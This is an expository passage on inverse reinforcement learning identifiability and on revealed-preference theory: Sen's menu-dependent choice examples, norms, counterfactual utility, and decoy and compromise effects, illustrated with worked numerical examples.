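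Now suppose that "switch" no longer moves the agent. She still gets the reward for the action, but the certificate stays where it is. If the first row is right, she still chooses between the two actions at even odds. If the second is right, she chooses "switch" 99.99 per cent of the time when she has the certificate, because she gains 9 and keeps it. Without the certificate, she would lose 9 and gain nothing by switching, so she chooses "stay" 99.99 per cent of the time. The two reward functions fitted the old environment equally well, but they lead to very different predictions in the new one.

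This is consistent with the proof by Ng and colleagues that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, because their rewards can depend on the state in which an action ends. If she is paid only when the certificate is actually sold, shaping doesn't change her choices in the new environment either. Every attempted sale in the old environment succeeded, so we can't tell from the records whether the reward was for attempting to sell or for having sold. Skalse and colleagues treat this as an ambiguity separate from potential shaping. It is harmless while the transition probabilities stay the same, but it can matter a great deal once they change.

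Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 simulation in which something similar happened. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk using a learned reward that also encoded how the ant's body moved. When they disabled two of its legs, it failed completely. The ant could develop a new crawling gait when its reward was learned by another method, which models a shaping term separately from the reward. This second method is proven to recover the true reward only when the environment is deterministic and the reward depends only on the state.

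### Adding a second discount factor or environment

The observer can narrow down the reward function by watching a less patient agent who shares it. The difference $w = v(1) - v(2)$ is 0 if the certificate is worthless and 10 in the second row of the table. The certificate pays $0.1w$ a year and trades at $0.9w$. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 who keeps it gives up $0.9w$ now for something worth $0.5w$ to her, so the logarithm of her odds of selling is $0.4w$. She sells 98.2 per cent of the time if $w$ is 10 and half the time if $w$ is 0.

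The observer can also work backwards from choices to $w$. If the impatient agent sells 60 per cent of the time, the logarithm of her odds is 0.405, so $w$ is about 1. The same calculation implies that she buys 40 per cent of the time when she has no certificate. If she buys 55 per cent of the time instead, no single reward function fits both agents, so the observer knows that some assumption is wrong.

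Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Consider two environments with the same states and actions, with discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and transition probabilities $T$ and $\tilde T$. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in every state. Each side is a change to the reward function that would leave behaviour in one of the environments as it was. The condition therefore requires that the only changes invisible in both are constants. If it holds, the two policies together determine the reward function up to an added constant, or else show that no common reward function exists.

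Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check, and prove that it is necessary as well as sufficient. For two agents and $n$ states, the observer builds a matrix with a block of rows $(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)$ for every action $a$. The observer can recover the reward function up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix, which is the number of its rows that are independent of each other, is $2n - 1$. For the certificate, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix is

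$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has rank 3, as required. If both agents had a discount factor of 0.9, the observer would watch the same behaviour twice, so the right half of the matrix would repeat the left and the rank would be only 2. Making "switch" ineffective for the second agent would bring the rank back to 3 even with both discount factors at 0.9, so that change of environment would be enough.

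A known deadline can also let the observer identify the reward function, as Cao and colleagues show by extending a 2021 result of Kim and colleagues. Suppose trading ends after ten years and the certificate is worth nothing afterwards. If $w$ is 10, the patient agent trades at even odds for nine years, and in the tenth she sells 99.99 per cent of the time if she has the certificate. Her choices in the last year depend only on the reward of selling, because there are no later years to consider. The observer must assume that the reward function stays the same from year to year and must know what the final state is worth. The agent must also be able to reach every state at a common date and to divide its time between the states in enough different ways.

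These conditions guarantee an answer only when the observer has unlimited data. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, misjudging the impatient agent's share of sales by one percentage point near 50 per cent shifts the estimate of $w$ by about 0.1. With 0.9 and 0.89, the same mistake shifts it by about 4, even though the rank is 3 in both cases. Rolland and colleagues therefore also calculate how far the matrix must be from failing the test when the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities.

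All these results assume that the agents share a reward function. This is like the previous section's assumption that people facing different menus have the same mix of tastes, and it can fail for the same reason. For example, people who differ in patience may also differ in what they want.

### Environments designed by the observer

Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments. Their agent's reward depends only on the state, and the agent always acts optimally, so the observer has no choice frequencies to work with. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the agent's behaviour in any environment. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, or rule out a constant reward for an agent that is always optimal. The second arises when two rewards lead to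 the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another.

An observer with complete control over the transition probabilities can eliminate the second kind as follows.

1. Divide the states into pairs, and let the agent either remain in its current state or cross to the other one in the pair. It goes to the state with the higher reward. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
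2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there for ever and a gamble that sends it for ever to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ or to the best state with probability $1 - \alpha$.
3. Raise $\alpha$ if the agent gambles and lower it if the agent stays, halving the remaining range each time. If the best state scores 1 and the worst 0, the state's reward is $1 - \alpha$ at the point where the agent is indifferent.

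The observer can run these tests in all states at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough, and this number grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

Few observers have that much control. An experimenter can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to the opposite one. Amin and Singh therefore also tested simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best combination of maze and method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average. For observers with a limited set of mazes, they propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

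### Rewards that no choice can reveal

Some parts of a reward function stay hidden however many environments the observer tries. Suppose we add 5 to a commuter's reward on every rainy day, whatever she does. She can't influence the weather, so she gets the same number of bonuses on any route, and her choices stay the same. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its present value, the observer can't determine the reward function up to a constant, however many agents they watch. This holds even if the agents are commuters in cities with different climates.

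Whether that matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless if every candidate reward function gives the same answer in the intended use. By that test, the hidden bonus makes no difference to a forecast of which route the commuter will take, in this city or in a wetter one. It does matter for predicting whether she would move somewhere dry, since by moving she can choose the weather she lives in, and for judging how well off she is. Even an unknown constant can matter if a new environment offers a way to stop commuting, such as retirement, whose reward the observer has never compared with the others.

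Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for predicting behaviour in a new environment without recovering the whole reward function. The prediction is safe exactly when observing an agent in the new environment would not rule out any more candidate reward functions. They tested this in a grid with 400 states, each combining a position with the direction of a wind that pushed the agent. The reward function remained ambiguous no matter how many agents they observed. But after they had observed four agents, each accustomed to a different mix of winds, every remaining candidate led to the right policy under a new mix.

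The same paper reports that the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials with randomly generated transition probabilities for 18 states and five actions. This is encouraging, but every action affects everything in these random environments, so they contain nothing like weather, which actions can't affect. In a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest, where productivity varies for reasons outside the firm's control, the rank was 552 when 799 was needed.

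### Assumptions in place of more data

An observer with only one environment can still get a single answer by restricting which reward functions are allowed. One common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. In the certificate example, staying and switching must then earn the same in state 1, so $0.1w = w$. This is true only when $w$ is 0, so the observer concludes that the certificate is worthless. Call two states linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same earlier state. Cao and colleagues show that, under this restriction and in environments without chance, the observer can recover the reward function up to an unknown constant if and only if chains of such links connect all the states. Some policies don't fit any reward that depends only on the state, from which the observer at least learns that the restriction is false.

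Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one action, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action, in every state. This removes the one free number in each state. In a 2026 study of people reading fiction in instalments, the anchor was giving up the story, with a reward of zero. That is plausible for readers, but the same assumption can be badly wrong elsewhere. If an observer assumes that staying earns nothing in either state of the certificate example, $w$ again has to be 0, even if holding the certificate really pays 1 a year. The mistaken model would fit every trade she made, but Rawat and Rust warn that such a model can still predict the wrong response to a change.

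A third option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. Rolland and colleagues did this for the investing firm, using its sales, existing capital and new investment. This reduced the unknowns from 8,000 rewards, one for each of 20 actions in each of 400 states, to three weights, which two environments were enough to determine exactly. If the list omits something managers care about, such as the size of their workforce, the method will attribute that concern to something on the list.

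### When beliefs are unknown too

So far the observer has known the discount factor and that the agent understands its environment. Rawat and Rust drop both assumptions. With two states and two actions, the observer must then infer four rewards, one discount factor and the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong, about four transition probabilities, all from a policy that consists of only two numbers.

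Suppose an agent with a certificate sells it 98.2 per cent of the time, and one without it buys 1.8 per cent of the time. At least three accounts fit exactly:

- She gets 1 a year from the certificate, the price is 9, and she is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5.
- The payment and the price are the same and her discount factor is 0.9, but she believes that any certificate she holds has a four in nine chance of vanishing before next year.
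- Her discount factor is 0.9 and she expects no losses, but keeping the certificate costs her 4 a year, buying it costs 4, and the other two actions cost nothing.

These call for different responses, since a guarantee against loss would change only the second agent's behaviour. Researchers usually exclude the second account by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the probabilities, make the same assumption implicitly. If "switch" has stopped working and the agent hasn't noticed, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude from her continuing to choose at even odds that the certificate is worthless.

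Researchers can sometimes assume the reward function and infer people's beliefs from their choices instead. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which it was fairly safe to assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the study could estimate what servers believed about their chances when they served in different directions. It attributed their departures from optimal play to distorted beliefs.

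Some errors in the assumed model of behaviour do more damage than others. If the observer uses $\lambda = 2$ when the truth is 1, every candidate reward function is doubled, but the ranking of courses of events stays the same. A wrong discount factor is worse. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for the impatient agent in the first account, her true rewards would imply even odds. That contradicts what she does, so the observer rejects the true reward function and keeps only false ones. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow the entropy formula. Their results also hold for a wider family of formulas, but the paper leaves open whether any of these describes people better. A later section takes up the harder question of whether behaviour could ever separate a reward function from the mistakes an agent makes in pursuing it.

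Rawat and Rust conclude that predictions about new environments depend on assumptions that are hard to verify, but they also report some successes. In a 2006 paper by Todd and Wolpin, a model estimated only on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. The treatment group served as a held-out environment, where a model with the wrong mixture of rewards and beliefs could easily have failed even after fitting the control group well.

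## The case that the menu is part of what people value

A fixed ranking, a softmax utility and a reward function all rate an option the same way regardless of what else is available. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, objects that people often care about how an option relates to the rest of the menu, so choices that look inconsistent can make good sense. He argues from such cases that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

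### The last apple

In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but she takes nothing because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

She takes nothing when her options are apple A or nothing, but she takes A when apple B is also available. No fixed ranking fits both choices, because it would have to rank A below taking nothing to explain the first and above it to explain the second. She also violates contraction consistency, because she stops choosing A when B is removed.

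A score that depends on the basket fits easily. Give her +1 for getting an apple and −2 for taking the last one.

| Basket | Score for taking nothing | Score for taking an apple | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Nothing |
| Two apples | 0 | 1 | An apple |

The exact numbers don't matter. Any positive value for the apple, with any penalty larger than that value, gives the same two choices.

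Suppose an observer only ever sees her at the far end of the table, where one apple is left each time. She takes nothing at every dinner. A guest with no manners who dislikes apples and scores them at −1 would also take nothing. Both guests give "take the apple" a total of −1, so they would behave alike even if they chose by softmax. With $\beta = 1$, each would take the apple 26.9 per cent of the time. To tell them apart, the observer needs to see them choose from a basket with two apples, where the polite guest usually takes one and the other guest does so much less often.

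Watching a guest choose from a basket of two apples doesn't fully explain why she leaves the last one. A third guest might leave it because everyone else has passed it over and she suspects it is bruised. Like the polite guest, she takes an apple when there are two. To distinguish them, the observer could let both inspect the last apple. If it's good, the suspicious guest takes it and the polite guest still leaves it.

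### Cake, steak and newspapers

Another of Sen's characters always takes the next-to-largest slice of cake, as Neumann (2007) recounts in *Choosing and Describing*. She takes the 100-gram slice when the only other slice is 120 grams. If someone adds a 150-gram slice, she takes the 120-gram one.

An observer who saw her choose only from pairs would get her preferences badly wrong. She takes the smaller slice every time, so her choices contain no cycles and fit a ranking with the smallest slice at the top. If she actually likes cake and is only avoiding the largest slice, that ranking is the reverse of her true one. Offering her three slices would reveal the mistake, because she would take the middle one, while someone who preferred small slices would take the 100-gram slice.

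The menu can also affect choices by giving the chooser information. Suppose someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. She would like tea just as much in either case, but the offer of cocaine would change what she believes about her host. Sen calls this the epistemic value of a menu. Luce and Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957, in which a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish from a menu of steak and fish. He switches to steak when the waiter adds that they also have snails and frog's legs, because he thinks only good restaurants serve such things or can cook a steak.

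Suppose the customer scores fish at 6, a good steak at 10 and a bad one at 0. If he thinks there's an even chance that the restaurant is good, steak is worth 5 on average and he orders fish. If the snails raise that chance to 90 per cent, steak is worth 9 and he orders it, though his scores for the meals haven't changed.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) therefore distinguishes menu-dependent information from menu-dependent criteria. The customer can say that he wants a well-cooked steak without mentioning the menu, but the guest wants to avoid taking the last apple, and whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. The distinction affects how we predict their choices. Once a friend has assured the customer that the restaurant is good, the snails should make no difference to his order, but no fact about the apple's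 quality would change what the polite guest does.

How a menu came about can matter too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a case from Gaertner and Xu (2004) in which someone reads the official newspaper while several others are on sale. The government then bans every paper except the official one and another that largely supports it, and she stops reading newspapers. Her old paper is still on sale, but buying it would now mean going along with the ban. If the other papers had gone bankrupt instead, she might have kept reading it, even though the menu would have been the same.

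### Why choices alone can't be inconsistent

Two statements can contradict each other on their own, but two choices conflict only if we assume something about what the person was trying to do. Taking nothing on Monday and an apple on Tuesday makes no sense if a guest wants only to eat fruit, but it makes sense if she also wants to be polite.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that economists need to know people's goals even if they judge only whether people pursue those goals coherently, and not the goals themselves, because the same choices can be coherent for one set of goals and incoherent for another. An economist who lists the options as "apple" and "nothing" has already made an assumption about goals, since this list leaves out manners.

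The same problem affects anyone who treats consistency as an empirical hypothesis. If the guest's choices violate contraction consistency, then either the list of options doesn't capture what she cares about, or she doesn't choose consistently, or both, and the observer can't tell which from her choices.

In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), Sen accepts that economists still have pragmatic reasons to use consistency conditions. But anyone who uses them has to explain why a particular person, with that person's concerns, should satisfy them.

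### Constraints people set themselves

The score of −2 implies that the guest weighs rudeness against the apple. She might instead believe that the last apple is not hers to take. Sen studied this possibility in a 1997 paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. A person with a self-imposed constraint first narrows the menu to the options she allows herself, then picks the one she likes best.

Sen showed that an observer can describe such choices as if the person were maximising a preference over the whole menu, provided that this as-if preference may change from one menu to another. On each menu, the as-if preference is her real ranking with every option she forbids herself moved below all the options she allows. Her real ranking puts taking an apple above taking nothing, however many apples are in the basket. The as-if preference has the same order when there are two apples, but puts taking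 nothing first when there is only one.

If a constraint rules out the same options on every menu, a single as-if ranking can describe the person's choices. A vegetarian who misses steak every day still never orders it, so her choices can pass every consistency test, and an observer would conclude that she prefers lentils to steak. That conclusion correctly predicts what she will order but is wrong about which meal she would enjoy more.

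Sen's 1997 paper also gives the example of a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but he won't rush to take it himself. An observer who knows only which chairs he picks would conclude that he likes the others better.

In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) modify revealed preference theory to include constraints of this kind. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the agent may not choose from it. For the apples, the list has one pair, which forbids taking A from {nothing, A}. The agent's choice from a menu must be at least as good as every option the norm allows on that menu. With the one-apple basket, the norm allows only "nothing", so the guest's choice reveals no preference. Her choice from the two-apple basket reveals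 that she likes apples. An observer who knows the norm therefore learns less from the one-apple basket, but avoids wrongly concluding that she prefers nothing to an apple.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people don't always obey norms. Someone who is very fond of mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, although he would leave the last pear. A penalty for taking the last fruit can account for this. If a mango is worth 3 to him and a pear 1, a penalty of 2 leaves the last mango at +1 and the last pear at −1. An absolute ban on taking the last fruit would wrongly predict that he leaves both.

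Another problem arises if the observer lists the forbidden pairs after seeing the choices. Bossert and Suzumura don't restrict where a norm comes from, so the observer could declare that some norm forbids every option the agent didn't take. Any record of choices would then pass the test.

### Describing the options more fully

Defenders of a fixed ranking can reply to Sen that the guest only seems inconsistent because the observer has given two different options the same name. The philosopher John Broome made this kind of reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using a character called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a circle. The circle disappears if staying at home when he could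 have gone mountaineering is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Maurice then ranks the cowardly way of staying at home last and the other way first.

Neumann gives a similar answer to Sen. An adequate description of an option should include every identifying feature that matters to the decision, such as being the largest slice or the only apple. It shouldn't include verdicts such as "rude", which would build the norm into the description. The guest then has an ordinary ranking, in which she prefers taking one apple of several to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. Her choices satisfy contraction consistency.

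Deciding how much of the menu to include in an option's description is difficult. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider the case where each description includes the entire menu. No option can then appear on two different menus, so no pair of choices can violate any consistency condition.

In the apple case, we can count how many choice functions each description rules out. Any three options (here nothing, A and B) form four menus of two or more options, which allow 24 choice functions.

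| What the description of an apple includes | Choice functions that fit a ranking, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Only which apple it is | 6 |
| Also whether it is the last one | 16 |
| Also the entire menu | 24 |

If "the last apple" is a separate option, the guest's choices from {nothing, A} and {nothing, B} can each go either way, which gives four combinations. On the other two menus, neither apple is the last. The guest takes A or B from {A, B}, and from {nothing, A, B} she must take either nothing or that same apple. This also gives four combinations, so 4 × 4 = 16 choice functions are allowed. In the eight that are excluded, the guest might, for example, take A when she must have an apple but B when she's also free to take nothing. A rule against taking the last apple can't explain that. An observer who includes the entire menu in the description of each option can explain it, but only because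 that observer could explain any choice, and a choice from one menu then gives no reason to expect a particular choice from another.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would qualify but an irrelevant change in the menu would not, so some circular preferences remain irrational. The observer therefore needs a standard for which preferences are rational, and can't get that standard from the choices.

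Bhattacharyya and colleagues set the limit differently. Before checking for consistency, the observer states when choosing an option from one menu is, given what the agent cares about, the same as choosing it from another. In the apple case, taking A from a basket of two is the same as taking it from a basket of five, but not the same as taking it from a basket of one. To do this, the observer must know which norms the agent cares about. Bossert and Suzumura believe that their modified theory lets traditional revealed preference and Sen's criticism coexist. Bhattacharyya and colleagues disagree, and say that the success of such repairs supports Sen, because each one relies on information about motives. They seem right about this, since the row with 16 in the table is the useful one, and the observer can't learn that from the choices alone.

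They also conclude that an observer can never be certain that an agent is incoherent, because people can have any number of concerns. The observer can say only that the agent is incoherent if the description of the options is correct and complete.

Testing descriptions by their predictions is more constructive. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) propose that a decision-maker attends to certain "motivationally salient" properties of the options and chooses the option whose salient properties she most prefers. These properties can belong to the option itself, such as being a fruit, or depend on the context, such as whether choosing the option would conform to a social norm.

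Two properties might be enough to describe the dinner guest's options, namely whether she gets a fruit and whether it is the last of its kind. This leaves three combinations to rank, and one ranking has to account for baskets of every size. It also applies to fruit that the observer has never seen her choose. If she ranks "fruit, not the last" above "no fruit" and "no fruit" above "fruit, the last", she should leave the last pear and take one of four plums. If she takes the last pear, the account is wrong and the observer has to revise it, whereas an account that described the options separately for each menu could never be wrong in this way.

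Dietrich and List also let the salient properties change with the context, as in framing effects. For example, a guest might think about manners only when her host is watching. This is often realistic, but if the observer can decide after each choice what the guest was attending to, the account can again explain almost anything. To predict her choices, the observer has to say in advance when her attention will shift.

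### When the outcomes of forgone options count

In the cases so far, people could know the relevant facts about the rest of the menu when they chose. They may also care about how things would have turned out if they had chosen differently. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study utilities that depend on both the outcome of a decision and the outcomes the alternatives would have produced.

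Regret is the best-known case. In experiments that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$ and the second requires the opposite, so no utility for money alone fits both. A formula that David Bell proposed in 1982 adds a term for how the outcome $y$ compares with the forgone outcome $y'$:

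$$y + 1 - \exp(-\lambda(y - y'))$$

The exponential makes regret at missing out stronger than pleasure at coming out ahead by the same amount. Koch and colleagues report that the formula reproduces both choices if the gambles are independent and $\lambda$ is, for example, at least 0.003.

People who compare outcomes in this way can also make cyclic choices. Take three gambles, each with three equally likely prizes: $a$ pays 2, 4 or 9, $b$ pays 1, 6 or 8, and $c$ pays 3, 5 or 7. Each pays 5 on average. Suppose someone cares only about getting a bigger prize than the gamble she turned down would have paid. If the gambles are independent, the probability is 5/9 that $a$ pays more than $b$, that $b$ pays more than $c$, and that $c$ pays more than $a$. So she picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$.

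Koch and colleagues answer that her preferences form a circle only if we describe the options by their prizes alone. If the description includes what the forgone gamble would have paid, "$a$ instead of $b$" and "$a$ instead of $c$" are different options, and her preferences are transitive. They prove more generally that preferences over decisions together with complete sets of possible outcomes satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility exactly when some counterfactual utility represents them.

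This is redescription again, with the same strengths and weaknesses. It shows that someone who feels regret can have coherent preferences, but it doesn't protect her from being exploited like Mr Jones, who bought the same property twice from an estate agent. If she considers each swap separately and forgets the gambles she gave up earlier, she will still pay for a series of swaps that returns her to the gamble she started with. If she instead compares each gamble with both of the others every time, each one beats 5/9 + 4/9 = 1 rival on average, so she has no reason to pay for any swap.

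Counterfactual utilities also create a problem for an observer, because nobody sees what the rejected options would have led to. In an example from Koch and colleagues, a judge can release people before trial or require cash bail. One in six will be rearrested if released, and one in seven if required to post bail. The judge assigns 1 point to a release that avoids a rearrest bail would have caused, and half a point to bail that prevents a rearrest release would have allowed. If each person's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14.3 per cent of cases and causes one in 11.9 per cent. Release scores 0.119 on average and bail 0.071, so the judge releases people even though more of them are rearrested than would be under bail.

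If bail instead never causes a rearrest, the same overall rates imply that it prevents a rearrest in 2.4 per cent of cases. Bail then scores 0.012 and release scores 0, so the same judge requires bail. Court records can't show which situation is true, because each person is either released or bailed. An observer who sees the judge release everyone therefore can't infer her values without knowing what she believes about outcomes that never happened. A judge with no interest in counterfactuals would also release everyone if she disliked requiring bail by more than 0.024 on a scale where avoiding a rearrest is worth 1.

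Koch and Imai (2025) identify when this problem doesn't arise. The expected score depends only on the overall rates if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each decision's outcome. With only two decisions, any utility of this form ranks policies the same way as some ordinary utility that ignores forgone outcomes. This kind of concern therefore makes an observable difference only on menus of at least three options.

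### What a learner would have to represent

If Sen is right, a program that learns someone's values has to score an option together with its menu. Suppose the polite guest always follows her rule, but the program fits a softmax model in which taking nothing has a utility of 0 and every apple has the same utility on every menu. Its best estimate of an apple's utility then depends on which baskets are in its data.

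| Share of baskets with only one apple (per cent) | Estimated utility of an apple, with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 90 | −2.29 |
| 50 | −0.35 |
| 10 | +1.59 |

In the middle row, the model predicts that she takes the last apple 41 per cent of the time, but she never takes it. The model treats a regular habit as noise, and more dinners with the same mix of baskets would not correct this error.

The program would do better with one term for the apple and another for taking the last of its kind. It would need baskets in which that second feature varies. Someone would also have to suggest the feature, or the program would have to search for it among many others that fit equally well. For the restaurant customer, the program would also have to represent what he believes about the steak and how the menu changes that belief. For the newspaper reader, it would need information about why the other papers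 disappeared.

To act for the guest, the program also has to know what she objects to. She might object to taking the last apple herself but, like the man with the chair, be pleased if someone handed it to her. Or she might want to leave it for the other guests, in which case handing it to her would still deprive them of it. Both explanations predict the same choice from every basket she could be passed, so the program would have to ask her or watch what happens when somebody else serves.

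## The case that stable preferences lie behind context effects

Many psychologists and behavioural economists think that people have a fixed ranking of their options, but that limited attention, mental shortcuts or the presentation of the options often keep them from choosing according to it. They can accept that Sen's polite guest acts on a real concern about the menu, but they treat most other changes in choice between menus as interference that an observer with a good enough model could remove.

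Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, gives a simple version of this idea. Suppose a diner values four dishes at 0, 1, 2 and 3, but notices fewer of her own preferences as the menu gets longer. Faced with all four, she sees only that the dish she values at 0 is the worst, so she would accept any of the others. When that dish is removed, the menu is short enough for her to see that the dish she values at 3 is the best, and she accepts only that one. Although her values stayed the same, her choices violate contraction consistency, because the dish she values at 1 was acceptable on the longer menu but not on the shorter one.

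### The attraction effect

The best-known evidence comes from Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose products in six categories, including cars, beers and television sets. Each product had two attributes. For instance, one six-pack of beer cost 80 cents less than another but scored 20 points lower on quality. A third six-pack, the decoy, could be no cheaper than the cheap one and score another 10 points lower. The cheap beer is clearly better than this decoy, but the expensive beer isn't, because it costs more. The researchers called the option that beats the decoy the target and the other the competitor.

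When students chose between two cars, 44 per cent picked car A. When the list also included a decoy for car A, 66 per cent picked car A, an increase known as the attraction effect.

The researchers also asked 93 of the students to choose again two weeks later without the decoys. The students switched between target and competitor 109 times in 558 choices. In 63 per cent of these switches, the student picked the target when the decoy was there and the competitor when it wasn't. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. Huber and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to students repeating their earlier choices. But because the same people faced both menus, a difference in tastes between groups can't explain the effect the way it did for the sushi restaurants.

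The effect is a problem for every random utility model, not only softmax. As with the sushi restaurants, adding an option in these models never changes anyone's ranking, so it can't raise another option's share. If 66 per cent pick car A from three cars, at least 66 per cent should pick it from two. Economists call this condition regularity. Even the nested logit satisfies it. In that model, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, whereas the decoy raised the share of the option it resembled.

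Theorists already knew of cases in which regularity should fail. A woman in a small town may be less keen on a hat if the shop has two of them, since a neighbour could buy the other. Like the polite guest, she has a reason that refers to the menu. Huber and colleagues argue that their effect doesn't depend on any such rule, and suggest several shortcuts that could produce it:

- The decoy stretches the range of quality on the list from 20 points to 30, so the expensive beer's 20-point lead may look smaller.
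- Students may compare the beers in pairs and pick the one with the most wins, and the decoy gives the target an easy win.
- Students may avoid the hard comparison between target and competitor, and settle for the easy one between target and decoy.

A student could use any of these shortcuts and still have a settled view of what quality is worth to her. The researchers also consider another explanation, that students assume every listed beer has buyers and so take the decoy as a sign that cheap beer is popular. The decoy would then give them information, as the snails did for the restaurant customer.

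### The compromise effect

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted a related effect that doesn't need a clearly inferior option. Suppose half of a shop's customers choose an expensive, high-quality camera and half choose a mid-priced one, and the shop then adds a cheap, basic camera. Simonson predicted that the mid-priced camera would gain on the expensive one, because customers who are unsure how much quality matters can easily justify a compromise. We might have expected the reverse, with the cheap camera taking customers mainly from the mid-priced one, which it resembles more. His experiments confirmed that brands tend to gain share when they become the middle option.

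Whether this contradicts random utility depends on what kind of gain it is. Here are two possible outcomes with invented numbers:

| Share of customers (per cent) | Expensive | Mid-priced | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cheap camera | 50 | 50 | – |
| After, with a relative gain | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| After, with an outright gain | 25 | 55 | 20 |

With a relative gain, the mid-priced camera loses some customers, but its odds against the expensive one rise from 1:1 to 3:2, which violates Luce's axiom. A random utility model can still fit the shares if 20 per cent of customers rank the cheap camera first, the expensive one second and the mid-priced one last, though it's hard to see why so many people would prefer both extremes to the middle. With an outright gain, the shares violate regularity, and no random utility model fits them.

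### When the attraction effect fails to appear

Later experimenters have often failed to find the attraction effect. It usually disappears when people taste a drink instead of reading its scores, or when they judge hotel rooms from photographs instead of quality ratings.

*Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no effect in choices between lotteries. Each lottery had three possible outcomes, which may have made it hard to see that the target was better than the decoy in every respect. Only one participant in each of two groups chose the decoy, so people evidently recognised it as a poor choice, even if they didn't notice which lottery it was inferior to. The paper also suggests that the decoy may have helped the competitor, which had a bigger top prize than either of the other two.

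On the other hand, Simonson cites two studies in which people played one of their chosen gambles for real money and still showed the effect. He also cites a 1987 study in which a fuller explanation of what the products' scores meant weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

The decoy effect seems to be real, but it depends on people reading simple descriptions and noticing that one option is clearly worse than another. That fits the behavioural view fairly well, since we wouldn't expect someone's values to depend on how easily she can spot an inferior lottery. It also means an observer can't apply the same correction for decoys everywhere.

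### What a reversal says about the ranking

Suppose a student picks the target when the decoy is present and the competitor when the decoy is absent. If she has a stable ranking, which of the two we should infer she prefers depends on what is interfering with her choices.

Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed a theory of limited attention in 2012. As de Clippel and Rozen (2021) explain in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, the theory gives each person a strict ranking, from which she picks the best option in her consideration set. Its only restriction on this set is that removing an option she hasn't noticed leaves the set unchanged. If she picks $x$ from a menu but picks something else once another option, $z$, is removed, the theory implies that she had noticed $z$ and prefers $x$ to it.

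1. If she hadn't noticed $z$, she would have considered the same options without it and picked $x$ again.
2. She didn't pick $x$ again, so she must have noticed $z$.
3. She picked $x$ when she had noticed both, so she ranks $x$ above $z$.

In the student's case, $z$ is the decoy, so limited attention implies that she prefers the target to the decoy, which is obvious from their scores. We still can't tell whether she prefers the target or the competitor.

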